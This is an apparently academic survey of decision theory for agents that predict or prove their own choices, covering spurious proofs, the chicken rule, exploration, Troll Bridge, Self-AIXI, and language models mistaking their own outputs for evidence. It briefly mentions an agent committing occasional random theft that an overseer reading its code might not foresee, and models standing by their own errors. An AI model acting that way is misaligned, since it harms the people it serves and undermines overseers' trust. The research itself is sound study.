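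Marušić would call the son evasive for settling by prediction a question that is his to decide. White answers that the son can admit that he would be responsible for his cruelty and still doubt that a decision now would prevent it. But White doesn't let a man who expects that he will eventually betray a friend's secret use that as an excuse to tell it today to impress people. Unlike the son, this man isn't trying to limit the harm his fault does.

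### The defence from transparency

Hájek objects that on the strong thesis, an agent's probabilities would vanish when it began to deliberate and reappear when it finished, without any new evidence. Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common whenever updating takes time. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler was guilty, found new evidence at lunch, and is now thinking it over in the garden. It would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident, and she hasn't yet reached a new figure. On their view, a deliberating agent is also between two states of belief.

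Hájek also asks why a deliberating agent should be less able to predict its choice than an onlooker who knows less about the agent's mind. Liu and Price answer with the philosopher Richard Moran's idea of transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you answer by considering whether it is raining, rather than by looking for evidence about your state of mind. Similarly, you normally answer "What will I do?" by considering what to do. While you are deliberating, you learn what you will do by deciding, rather than by predicting it from evidence.

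In their example, a guest has repeatedly failed to predict whether he will order toast the next day. One morning, the owner of the guesthouse asks him whether he will have toast and also whether he expects to order it today. While he is still deciding, the second question is the same as the first. This also explains why the probability an agent assigns to an act is a poor reason for doing it. That probability is supposed to come from the agent's decision, so it can't also support the decision.

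A phone in the guest's pocket could still predict his order from his past behaviour. Liu and Price allow this, but they deny that the phone is part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for his choice. They also allow that he might remember yesterday's estimate, and that someone might call it a probability he still has. Transparency therefore supports a narrower claim than the strong thesis seemed to make. An agent may have access to an estimate of what it will choose, but it can't use that estimate to settle what to choose.

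### Applying the arguments to an artificial agent

Liu and Price describe two imaginary machines that choose at random. One tosses an internal coin and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. The other unplugs its whole processor and tosses it like a coin, so it can't consider any evidence until the processor is plugged back in. Whether a machine can predict its choice while making it may therefore depend on how it is built.

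The other arguments are mainly about people, so applying them to the purchasing assistant needs further argument. Its developers can find out how likely it is to name A without using bets. If its answer always begins "Order from supplier", they can read the probability of "A" from the network at the next token. If it reasons in writing first, that probability depends on the particular reasoning it produced, so they would have to run the request many times and count the answers.

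This makes premise 1 of the betting argument less important, because an act can have a measurable probability without a betting rate. But if the assistant names A in 800 of 1,000 runs, the figure of 0.8 describes how the program behaves. The strong thesis is about an agent's beliefs, and the figure doesn't show that the assistant is 80% confident it will name A.

Developers could also offer the bet to one run and have a second run, which never sees the offer, choose the supplier, so that the agent wouldn't need time to forget the bet. The price the first run accepts could then reveal what it expects the second to do. Levi could reply that the first run is predicting and only the second is deliberating, so neither run does both.

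Spohn's premise that act probabilities are no guide to what to choose still holds for the assistant's ordinary choice. Rabinowicz's point about saving effort also applies. If the assistant names A in 99% of runs on similar requests, a full comparison may not be worth the effort unless something relevant has changed, such as B's price.

It is harder to say whether the argument from freedom applies to a program, because it isn't clear in what sense a program's output is up to it. The practical advice about managing faults doesn't depend on the answer. An assistant that exceeds its budget in 30% of long negotiations has a good reason to ask for a spending limit before it starts, but not to overspend today on the grounds that it would probably do so later anyway.

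Transparency may fail in a language model that reasons in writing. If the model writes "I will probably choose A" before comparing the suppliers, that sentence could make it more likely to choose A even if B is better, just as an announced prediction could. A person can make the same mistake, but the model's written estimate is automatically an input to its choice.

If the sampler always takes the most probable token and every run starts from the same input, the developers' figure for A will normally be 0 or 1. Suppose they tell the assistant that the figure is 1 for its exact current input, which includes their message. If the assistant accepts this as certain before comparing the suppliers, then on Levi's view it no longer has a choice to make, although its program may still have to compare them to produce the answer. An agent that can prove such facts from its own source code faces further,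 formal problems.

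## Agents that prove or learn facts about their own outputs

A deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. An agent that has its own source code and can prove theorems may therefore be able to prove what it will output before it acts. Some philosophers think such an agent would no longer have a choice. Formal agents also have a more concrete problem, because a proof that they won't output B can support absurd conclusions about what would happen if they output B.

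### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* describes the agent and its world as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The world pays the agent whatever amount it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

"If I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y."

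If the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe.

The problem comes from the meaning of "if" in mathematical logic, where "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. The sentence is therefore true whenever X is false. So if the agent doesn't take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $0" and "if I take the $10, I get $10" are both true.

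Let P be the sentence "If I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0." The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent will find a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the $5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the two programs, so the agent's proof system can prove step 5.
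7. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove P.
8. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

By Löb's theorem (1955), a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A consistent system can therefore prove this conditional only for sentences it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the conditional seems to express no more than trust in the system's own proofs, so one might expect the system to be able to prove it for any P. The argument uses the theorem only at step 7. The earlier steps show that P would be true if it were provable, but not that it is provable.

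The agent makes no logical error, and P is true because the agent takes the $5. Its mistake is using P to compare the options, even though the second half of P is true only because the agent never takes the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof of P a spurious proof. Further thought doesn't help, because the agent's choice makes P true.

The agent's program treats the two bills differently, but a more balanced agent can have the same problem. Such an agent could accept any proof of what both options pay, then take the better one. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the world's program is so simple that the correct proof is very short. But if someone replaces that program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

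An agent that uses conditional probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, conditioning on taking it requires dividing zero by zero. If it allows a small chance that a hardware fault makes it take the $10, it can do the calculation, but the answer can still be unreasonable. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that is sure it will take the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because it would only go right if it were malfunctioning. It may therefore go left regardless of where the paths lead.

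### The chicken rule

One repair is the "chicken rule", which makes the agent take any option it has proved it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, the rule breaks the argument at step 2. The agent can prove from the world's program that taking the $10 pays 10. If P were provable too, taking the $10 would pay both 10 and 0, so the agent could prove that it doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and P would be false. Step 5 no longer follows, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

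Scott Garrabrant says that an agent with a rule like this will, given enough time, prove that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 10 (in the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, 2018, an online version of the same material). If its proof system is sound, the agent never proves which option it will reject, so it never has to act on the rule.

The drawback of this rule is that the agent can't prove its own choice in advance, even when an onlooker easily could. The rule also has to cover every form of such a proof. Garrabrant warns that an agent with a haphazard method of finding proofs might fail to prove "I take 5" but succeed in proving "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". It could then use the second statement to complete the circular argument without triggering the rule.

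An agent that ignores proofs about its own choice can still be misled by proofs about another agent. In Garrabrant's example, the agent has a twin with the same source code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that its twin takes the $5, so taking the $10 seems to pay $0. It can also prove that the two always choose alike, so taking the $10 seems to pay $10. If both agents default to the $5 when their proofs conflict, they both take it, which makes what each proved about its twin true.

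### Exploration as self-override

Another repair is random exploration. With a small probability, the agent replaces the output it would have chosen with a random one, in effect overriding itself. Over many similar problems, it observes what each option pays. For example, an agent that occasionally takes the $10 at random will see that doing so pays $10.

The agent must actually explore. Garrabrant points out that if it never took the $10, its belief that it might would be unjustified. It also must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. *Embedded Agency* suggests making the agent take a different option whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is a milder form of the chicken rule.

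Some experiments are too harmful to run even once, such as an agent shutting itself off to find out what happens. Garrabrant considers an agent that almost never explores but simulates worlds in which its random choices came out differently. This works only if nothing else in the environment responds to what the agent does in those other worlds.

Exploration also doesn't show the agent how others respond to its policy. Garrabrant observes that a private source of randomness sets the agent's action much as an outside intervention would, so it lets the agent follow CDT. In *Embedded Agency*'s example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An occasional random theft may benefit the applicant, because the interviewer might not foresee it or might not think a single anomaly worth punishing. But an applicant whose policy is to steal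 won't get the job. A guard who judged theft by the results of exploration would wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing is beneficial.

### Logical induction

A third repair is to let the agent be uncertain about mathematical facts, including its own output, until it has done enough computation. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The sentences can be about the results of long computations or about the algorithm's own probabilities.

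The idea is based on a stock market in which a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by Garrabrant and colleagues, explains that the prices must, roughly, prevent any trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently from earning unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm finds such prices by combining many traders into one, adding more each day, and setting prices at which the combined trader would not trade.

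For the purchasing assistant, one of these sentences could be "my program outputs A on this request." Even if the assistant knows its own source code, it could give this sentence a probability of 0.7 before it finishes deliberating. The guarantees hold only in the long run, so the probability on a particular day may be poor. Being uncertain about its output also isn't enough for the agent to work out what would follow from the option it rejects. Researchers therefore usually combine logical induction with exploration, but this combination also has a problem.

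### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which includes random exploration. *Passing Troll Bridge* uses a version in which the agent gets 1 for a deliberate crossing, 0 for an exploratory crossing, and 0.5 for staying away.

Suppose the agent estimates the value of crossing from its past crossings, and its initial estimate is below 0.5. It never crosses deliberately, so every crossing it observes is exploratory and yields 0. Its estimate falls towards 0, which is accurate only for exploratory crossings. If its initial estimate had been high enough, it would have crossed deliberately, received 1 nearly every time, and gone on crossing. Keeping separate records of exploratory and deliberate crossings wouldn't help the pessimistic agent, because it would have no deliberate crossings to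 record.

*Troll Bridge*, a forum post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, finds this unremarkable, since a learner can get across if it starts out optimistic. An agent that reasons logically has a worse problem. Suppose a safe crossing pays 10, an explosion pays −10 and staying away pays 0. The agent sometimes explores, and otherwise takes the option with the higher expected value. It is certain of anything it can prove. It can reason as follows:

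1. Suppose I can prove that if I cross, I get −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. I was certain that crossing was worse than staying away, so I can't have crossed because it looked better. I must have been exploring, or my logic is inconsistent.
3. The troll blows up the bridge in either case, so I get −10.
4. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing pays −10.

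The agent therefore never crosses deliberately, although doing so would have been safe. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its payoff by only 0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed.

The chicken rule produces the same result if the troll punishes crossings that the rule causes, so the repairs that block the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem create a new one here. The post compares the agent to an EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem, because each avoids an act that would indicate something wrong inside it.

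In the original version of the troll bridge problem, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent's logic is inconsistent, and the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is best. One commenter defends the agent's refusal to cross, arguing that it would have to prove its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. A reply compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it. The player has to work out where the move leads before calling it mad. The commenter has a point about an agent that acts only on proofs, but an agent that can weigh probabilities and thinks its logic is almost certainly consistent has no good reason to be sure that the bridge will blow up.

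The post also claims that an exploring agent based on logical induction could cross safely for a long time, then discover the argument and stop. It omits the proof. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls the argument sketchy and suggests that some agents of this kind can keep crossing. Whether they can seems to depend on how strongly a new proof affects their beliefs. If a proof changes beliefs only gradually, the argument may fail at step 2. This defence is awkward because an agent normally does better by believing what it has proved.

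Both problems depend on Löb's theorem, so one could also change the agent's logic so that the theorem no longer holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three principles that, together with self-referential sentences, lead to the theorem. Roughly, an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has the beliefs it has, and it believes every theorem of its logic. Many standard models of knowledge and belief include all three, and the paper shows that these models become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid this. A weaker logic can block a spurious proof, but the agent still needs a way to work out what the rejected option would have yielded.

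### Self-AIXI

Other researchers have studied agents that learn to predict their own actions instead of proving facts about them. Most of this work builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans over all possible future actions. No computer could run it, and it treats itself as separate from its environment.

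*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. For each possible next action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action and then acting as it predicts it will. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

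Suppose the purchasing assistant orders paper today and toner tomorrow, and today's choice affects tomorrow's prices. AIXI would compare every plan for the two orders, whereas Self-AIXI would compare only the paper suppliers, using a prediction of the toner order it will place. If it predicts a bad toner order, it may choose the wrong paper supplier. But each choice improves on what it had predicted, and it learns to predict itself from these improved choices, so its later estimates assume better choices.

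Catt and colleagues say they prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. The result requires the agent's predictions of its own actions to become accurate. To ensure this, the agent must give some initial probability to the policy it follows, a condition known as a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange because the agent's policy depends on its beliefs, so adding that policy to the possibilities it considers changes its beliefs, which can change the policy again. Catt and colleagues assume the condition without showing that their agent meets it.

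*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the proof's assumptions are unjustified and suggests exploration as a remedy. It then proves, without those assumptions, that the exploring agent's performance eventually comes close to the best possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) rebuilds Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same device. No ordinary program can reproduce such an oracle exactly, though some oracles can be approximated in the limit.

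### An agent's own act as evidence about similar agents

Self-AIXI's two sets of beliefs are separate, so it learns only about its policy from its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. The paper's agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together. When the agent takes an action, it gives less weight to universes in which that action was unlikely. If those universes also contain agents that resemble it, its expectations about those agents change too.

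They illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent plays against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent isn't sure that its opponent is an exact copy. It gives a probability of 0.4 to universes where both cooperate, 0.4 to those where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed outcomes. Conditional on its own choice, the opponent makes the same choice with probability 0.8. The expected rewards are:

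Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent therefore cooperates. If it treated its choice as an intervention instead, it would expect the opponent to cooperate with probability 0.5 either way, so cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2. Meulemans and colleagues chose conditioning, as in EDT, partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

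The agent's initial beliefs must link its policy to its environment, because Meulemans and colleagues prove that without such a link it behaves just like an agent with separate beliefs. They argue that such links are reasonable because AI systems often share a base model, and different systems may find similar solutions to the same task. A universe with similar agents also has a shorter description than one where every agent is different. They prove that a prior that favours short descriptions always contains such a link.

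The main results of Meulemans and colleagues also require a grain of truth, meaning that the agent gives some initial probability to the universe it is actually in. Its predictions of itself and others then almost surely become accurate. In repeated games, such agents eventually come close to a state where each responds optimally to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues also show how to construct sets of universes that satisfy the condition, using either reflective oracles or a device they introduce.

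To avoid dividing by zero, they require the agent to give every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough. But this doesn't ensure that the agent is right about actions it never takes. It might believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never discover that this is false. The belief can persist even if the agent accurately predicts everything that actually happens. The agent is then in much the same position as one that rejects the $10 because of a spurious proof.

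### What "if I output B" means

Nobody has a general account of what "if I output B" means to an agent that knows it outputs A. *Embedded Agency* lists this among the major open problems in decision theory. The main concern is that nobody can fully explain how an agent that is part of the world should compare its options, even when the choice is as simple as whether to pick up a $10 bill. The possibility that future machines will fail to pick up the bill is a lesser concern.

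An engineer outside the problem can replace the agent's program with one that outputs B and see what happens. A commenter on *On decision-prediction fixed points* argues that an agent inside the problem can do the same, because someone who knows exactly what a chess program will do can still ask what would follow from a different move. The reply is that a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of the program's code would reach a contradiction by supposing a different move, and anything follows from a contradiction. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, another commenter suggests that an agent which knows its own action should consider someone almost like itself who acts differently. Garrabrant agrees and asks how the agent would do that.

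People seem to manage without a theory. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would take the $5 only if she were blind. This belief is odd but harmless, because she still takes the $10. A formal agent with an equally odd belief about taking the $10 can end up taking the $5.

An option's value can depend on what the agent means by supposing that it outputs that option. In an ordinary order, the purchasing assistant can suppose that it names B and see from the price list that the order would be worth 6. In the copy case, the assistant may have proved that its program outputs A, so that last night's copy also named A. If "I output B" then means that a fault changes only today's output, last night's order still went to A and is worth 10. If it means that the program itself returns B, the copy also named B, and the order is worth 6.

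## Whether a model should treat its own past outputs as evidence

Whatever a language model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. Suppose the purchasing assistant learned its job from the records of an experienced buyer. She always phoned A's warehouse first, then ordered from A if its stock was sound and from B if it was defective. The records contain her orders but not her phone calls. The assistant can't phone anyone, so it names A and B about as often as she did. If the sampler happens to pick B, the assistant may go on to write that A's stock is defective, because the buyer ordered from B only when it was, even though nobody has checked the stock this time.

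In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) say a model deludes itself when it mistakes its own actions for evidence about the world. In their example, an imagined fast-food AI tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it and it agrees that the menu is tacos, but when the customer asks again, it answers "cheeseburgers". They propose that a model treat its own actions as interventions and everything it observes as evidence.

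### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box she opened and what she found, but not of what she knew beforehand.

The model works well as a predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When it sees her open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there:

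P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

In this formula, 1 is the probability that she opens box 1 if the prize is in box 1, and 0 is the probability that she opens box 1 if the prize is in box 2.

Now the model has to open a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking each box half the time, and it happens to pick box 1. If it conditions on this pick as it would on hers, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain of finding the prize if it had picked box 2, but it will find the frog half the time.

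Under intervention, the pick has the same probability, c, wherever the prize is, because the model picked without knowing:

P(prize in 1 | do(model picks 1)) = (c × ½) ÷ (c × ½ + c × ½) = ½

The pick therefore tells the model nothing about the boxes, and it expects to find the prize with probability 1/2.

An EDT agent that knew how it had picked would also arrive at 1/2, because it would condition on a blind pick of box 1 rather than an expert's, so this doesn't show that CDT is right and EDT is wrong. The error comes from applying a fact about the expert's picks to the model's own. In the copy case, by contrast, today's output and last night's answer come from the same program, so today's output can be good evidence about last night's order.

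The calculation also depends on knowing what causes what. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the player had picked, the expert's records would look exactly the same, but picking box 1 would guarantee that the prize was there. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this difficulty with a diagram in which slippery pavement causes rain, which can fit the same probabilities as one in which rain makes the pavement slippery.

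### When someone else replaced the pick

Ortega and colleagues don't discuss overrides, but Bayes' rule extends their example to them. The derivation that follows is such an extension, not a result from their paper. Suppose the model picks box 1, and a supervisor who identifies the right box 90% of the time opens box 2 instead. Then

P(prize in 2 | supervisor opens 2) = (0.9 × ½) ÷ (0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½) = 0.9

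If a random process replaced the pick, it was equally likely to open box 2 wherever the prize was, so the probability stays at 1/2.

The executed action is the same in both cases, so the correct update depends on who or what produced it. Mistaking the supervisor's choice for its own would leave the model at 1/2, ignoring what he knew, while the opposite mistake would move it to 0.9 for no good reason. If the model assigns probability w to the replacement having come from the supervisor, and 1 − w to the random process, the probability that the prize is in box 2 is 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w), or 0.7 when w is 1/2.

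The absence of an override can also be evidence. Suppose half of a model's picks are right, and its supervisor judges 90% of the picks he checks correctly and changes the ones he thinks are wrong. If he checks every pick, one that he leaves alone is right with probability 0.9. If he checks only half of them, chosen at random, he leaves a right pick alone with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and a wrong one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A pick that he leaves alone is then right with probability 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.55), or about 0.63.

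A model's own output can be evidence for the same reason the supervisor's is. Suppose the assistant adds up a long invoice, and it gets such totals right 90% of the time. The figures on the invoice influenced the total it wrote, so it can rely on that total in later steps about as much as on one from a clerk with the same error rate. The rule that Ortega and colleagues propose assumes that an agent has already drawn every conclusion its observations support, so it can't learn anything more from its actions. Real models haven't drawn all those conclusions, so they can learn from their past outputs. A past output is evidence about a fact to the extent that the process that produced it had access to that fact, as a careful sum does and a blind pick doesn't.

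### Long sequences and Thompson sampling

In a longer task, actions and observations alternate. Ortega and colleagues have the model choose its next action, A, from

P(Aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

where the a's are its past actions and the o's are its past observations. For each hypothesis about the hidden fact, the model multiplies the initial probability by the probability of each observation, given the action that came before it. It leaves out the probability that an expert would have taken those actions. It then averages what the expert would do next under each hypothesis, weighted by the results.

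An easier way to do the same thing is to draw one hypothesis at random from the model's current beliefs and act as the expert would if it were true. This is Thompson sampling, a method for learning by trial and error. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because an uncertain model will draw different hypotheses at different times.

Ortega and colleagues test the rule on a game with five arms, like a row of slot machines. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The model doesn't know which arm is best, so it starts by giving each a probability of 0.2. If it pulls arm 3, its probability that arm 3 is the best becomes:

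| Result of the pull | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| No reward | 0.33 | 0.08 |

A model that treats its own pull of arm 3 as evidence becomes more confident that arm 3 is the best even when the pull gives no reward. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, while a failure is only three times as likely if it isn't, so the pull outweighs the failure. After five pulls of arm 3 without a reward, the model would be 89% sure that arm 3 was the best.

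Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one run, but it pulled one bad arm 19 times in another run and a different bad arm 14 times in the third. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and pulled the best arm at least four times in the last five rounds of every run. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

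### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A language model doesn't calculate with explicit hypotheses, so it has to learn the rule from training. Ortega and colleagues propose two kinds of training signal. The one for observations is factual teaching, which is ordinary next-token training on what actually happened.

Counterfactual teaching trains the model to choose actions. The model gives a probability to each action the expert might take, then draws its own action from those probabilities. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what she would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to her action, but the episode continues from the model's own action.

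For example, suppose a player must choose between two boxes twice before seeing what is inside. In the expert's records, the second pick always repeats the first, so a model that imitates the records learns to repeat itself. Under counterfactual teaching, the model makes its first pick blindly, and the expert's advice for the second pick matches the first only half the time. The model therefore learns that its first pick is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues prove that the two signals together produce the right probabilities in general, if the model is flexible enough to represent them.

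This procedure closely resembles DAgger, which Li and colleagues adapted for language-model agents, but Ortega and colleagues point out that the purposes differ. DAgger helps a student that has reached situations the teacher's records don't cover, and a student that could already copy the teacher perfectly would hardly need it. This procedure addresses self-delusion, which persists no matter how accurately the model copies the records or how many it has.

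The remedy needs an expert who can see the hidden fact and is available throughout training. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because the model's pick will sometimes differ from the recorded one, and the record doesn't show what the expert would have advised next. Developers can't substitute another record that begins with the model's pick, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that episode. Ortega and colleagues leave this problem open, and it is serious for language models, which first learn from text that people wrote for other purposes.

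Conversation adds a further difficulty: any token may come from the user or the model, so the model would have to learn to treat the same token in two ways, depending on who wrote it. Three tokens with two possible values each have 8 possible histories, but 64 if the model must also track whether it wrote each one.

### When the problem disappears

If the model sees everything that guided the expert, conditioning and intervention give the same answer. If a label marks the correct box, for example, the model's pick adds no information. The problem is also small if later observations soon reveal the hidden fact. An email from A's warehouse confirming that its stock is sound would outweigh anything the assistant might infer from having named B. The problem is worst when observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more.

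Training a model on its own outputs can also help, provided the training data include the results. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested this with a simulated padlock that opens when 15 switches are in the right positions. Ten positions were the same in every game, and five changed at random. Experts knew the whole code, so the lock opened as soon as they set the last switches. A small model trained on the experts' games learned the ten fixed positions and guessed the rest, but it expected the lock to open after its own guesses too.

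They then trained the model on its own games, marking a game as a failure when it hadn't found the code. The gap between the model's predictions and the true chance of success, measured by KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had learned when its guesses were likely to be wrong, but its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Training a model on its own outputs without marking the failures can make things worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model which learns from a web full of its own text will only have its delusions confirmed.

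Douglas and colleagues also describe a model that draws the wrong conclusion about its future outputs. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random, and developers then ask it for a winner's moves. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, and the model starts with a heart equally often. If it started with a diamond, however, it would choose diamonds in the other two rounds and be certain to win. Its mistake is to treat its first card as evidence that a random player will choose the others.

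Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The probability that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. As with Self-AIXI, the model's choices improve as it comes to predict its own later choices correctly. Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

### The brain's copy of its motor commands

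Ortega and colleagues compare their rule to a mechanism in the nervous system. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efferent copy, to the sensory system. The sensory system can then allow for the sensations the movement should produce, so it doesn't attribute them to something outside the body. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

The comparison is also useful for overrides, because a copy of the command would let the brain notice when an arm has moved in a way it didn't order. The text a language model reads contains no such copy. Markers show which turn each token belongs to, but whoever controls the text can insert words into the model's turn. The model's internal activations may supply some of the missing information. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants were less uncertain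 about the next token after reading their own text than after another model's. This finding doesn't establish whether models can use that difference to detect a replaced output.

### Experiments on language models

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on the models' own outputs, which should reduce self-delusion for the same reason it did in the padlock game. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results. Most of them measure whether a model repeats an earlier output or departs from it, which is only indirect evidence of what the model treats as true.

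The experiment closest to the five-arm game is in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a history of randomly chosen pulls on ten arms, with one arm appearing up to 100 extra times, so an arm's frequency was unrelated to how good it was. The 2-billion-parameter model still chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning reduced the bias but didn't remove it, with the rate falling from 70% to 35% in histories with at most ten repetitions.

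*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, such as "The answer is 3" after the question "What is 1 + 1?" By the reasoning in the prize-or-frog problem, the user's statement might be evidence, since the user may know something, but an unsupported statement of the model's own is not. The models tended to do the opposite, correcting the user's errors more often than their own. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average "blind spot", or relative drop in accuracy when the error was the model's own, was 64.5%. For example, a drop from 80% to 28.4% would be a blind spot of this size.

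Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors, so they may have continued without checking their apparent output rather than come to believe it. But "Wait" is also a cue, because it often comes just before a correction in the text that models learn from. Tsui found that the typical example in ordinary question-and-answer training sets contained no words like "Wait", while the typical examples in two sets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors cut the blind spot by 76%.

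Planted errors may exaggerate the problem. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answer for the rest. The design also can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears, since an error in the user's message always comes before a new turn.

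Models that reason at length seem to recover better from earlier errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), inserting errors into a model's reasoning lowered success rates by an average of 78.1% for models under 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which recovered much better, whoever had written the start of the reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar contrast in long tasks. The more wrong answers the researchers put in the models' histories, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even large ones. But Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

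Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Contextual Drag*. They tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The new attempts contained errors with a similar structure to the old ones, even when the model had correctly judged the earlier attempt to be wrong. The rejected attempt still influences the next one, but this isn't quite self-delusion, because the model isn't treating the rejected answer as evidence. A complete failed solution may give a model more to copy than a wrong final answer does, which could explain why the Qwen3 models did better.

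A model's stated confidence doesn't settle what it believes either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence models state after answering predicts whether they will stand by the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. This was also true of reasoning models. Giving an answer might have raised the models' confidence in it, as self-delusion would predict, but an earlier preference might equally have produced both the answer and the confidence.

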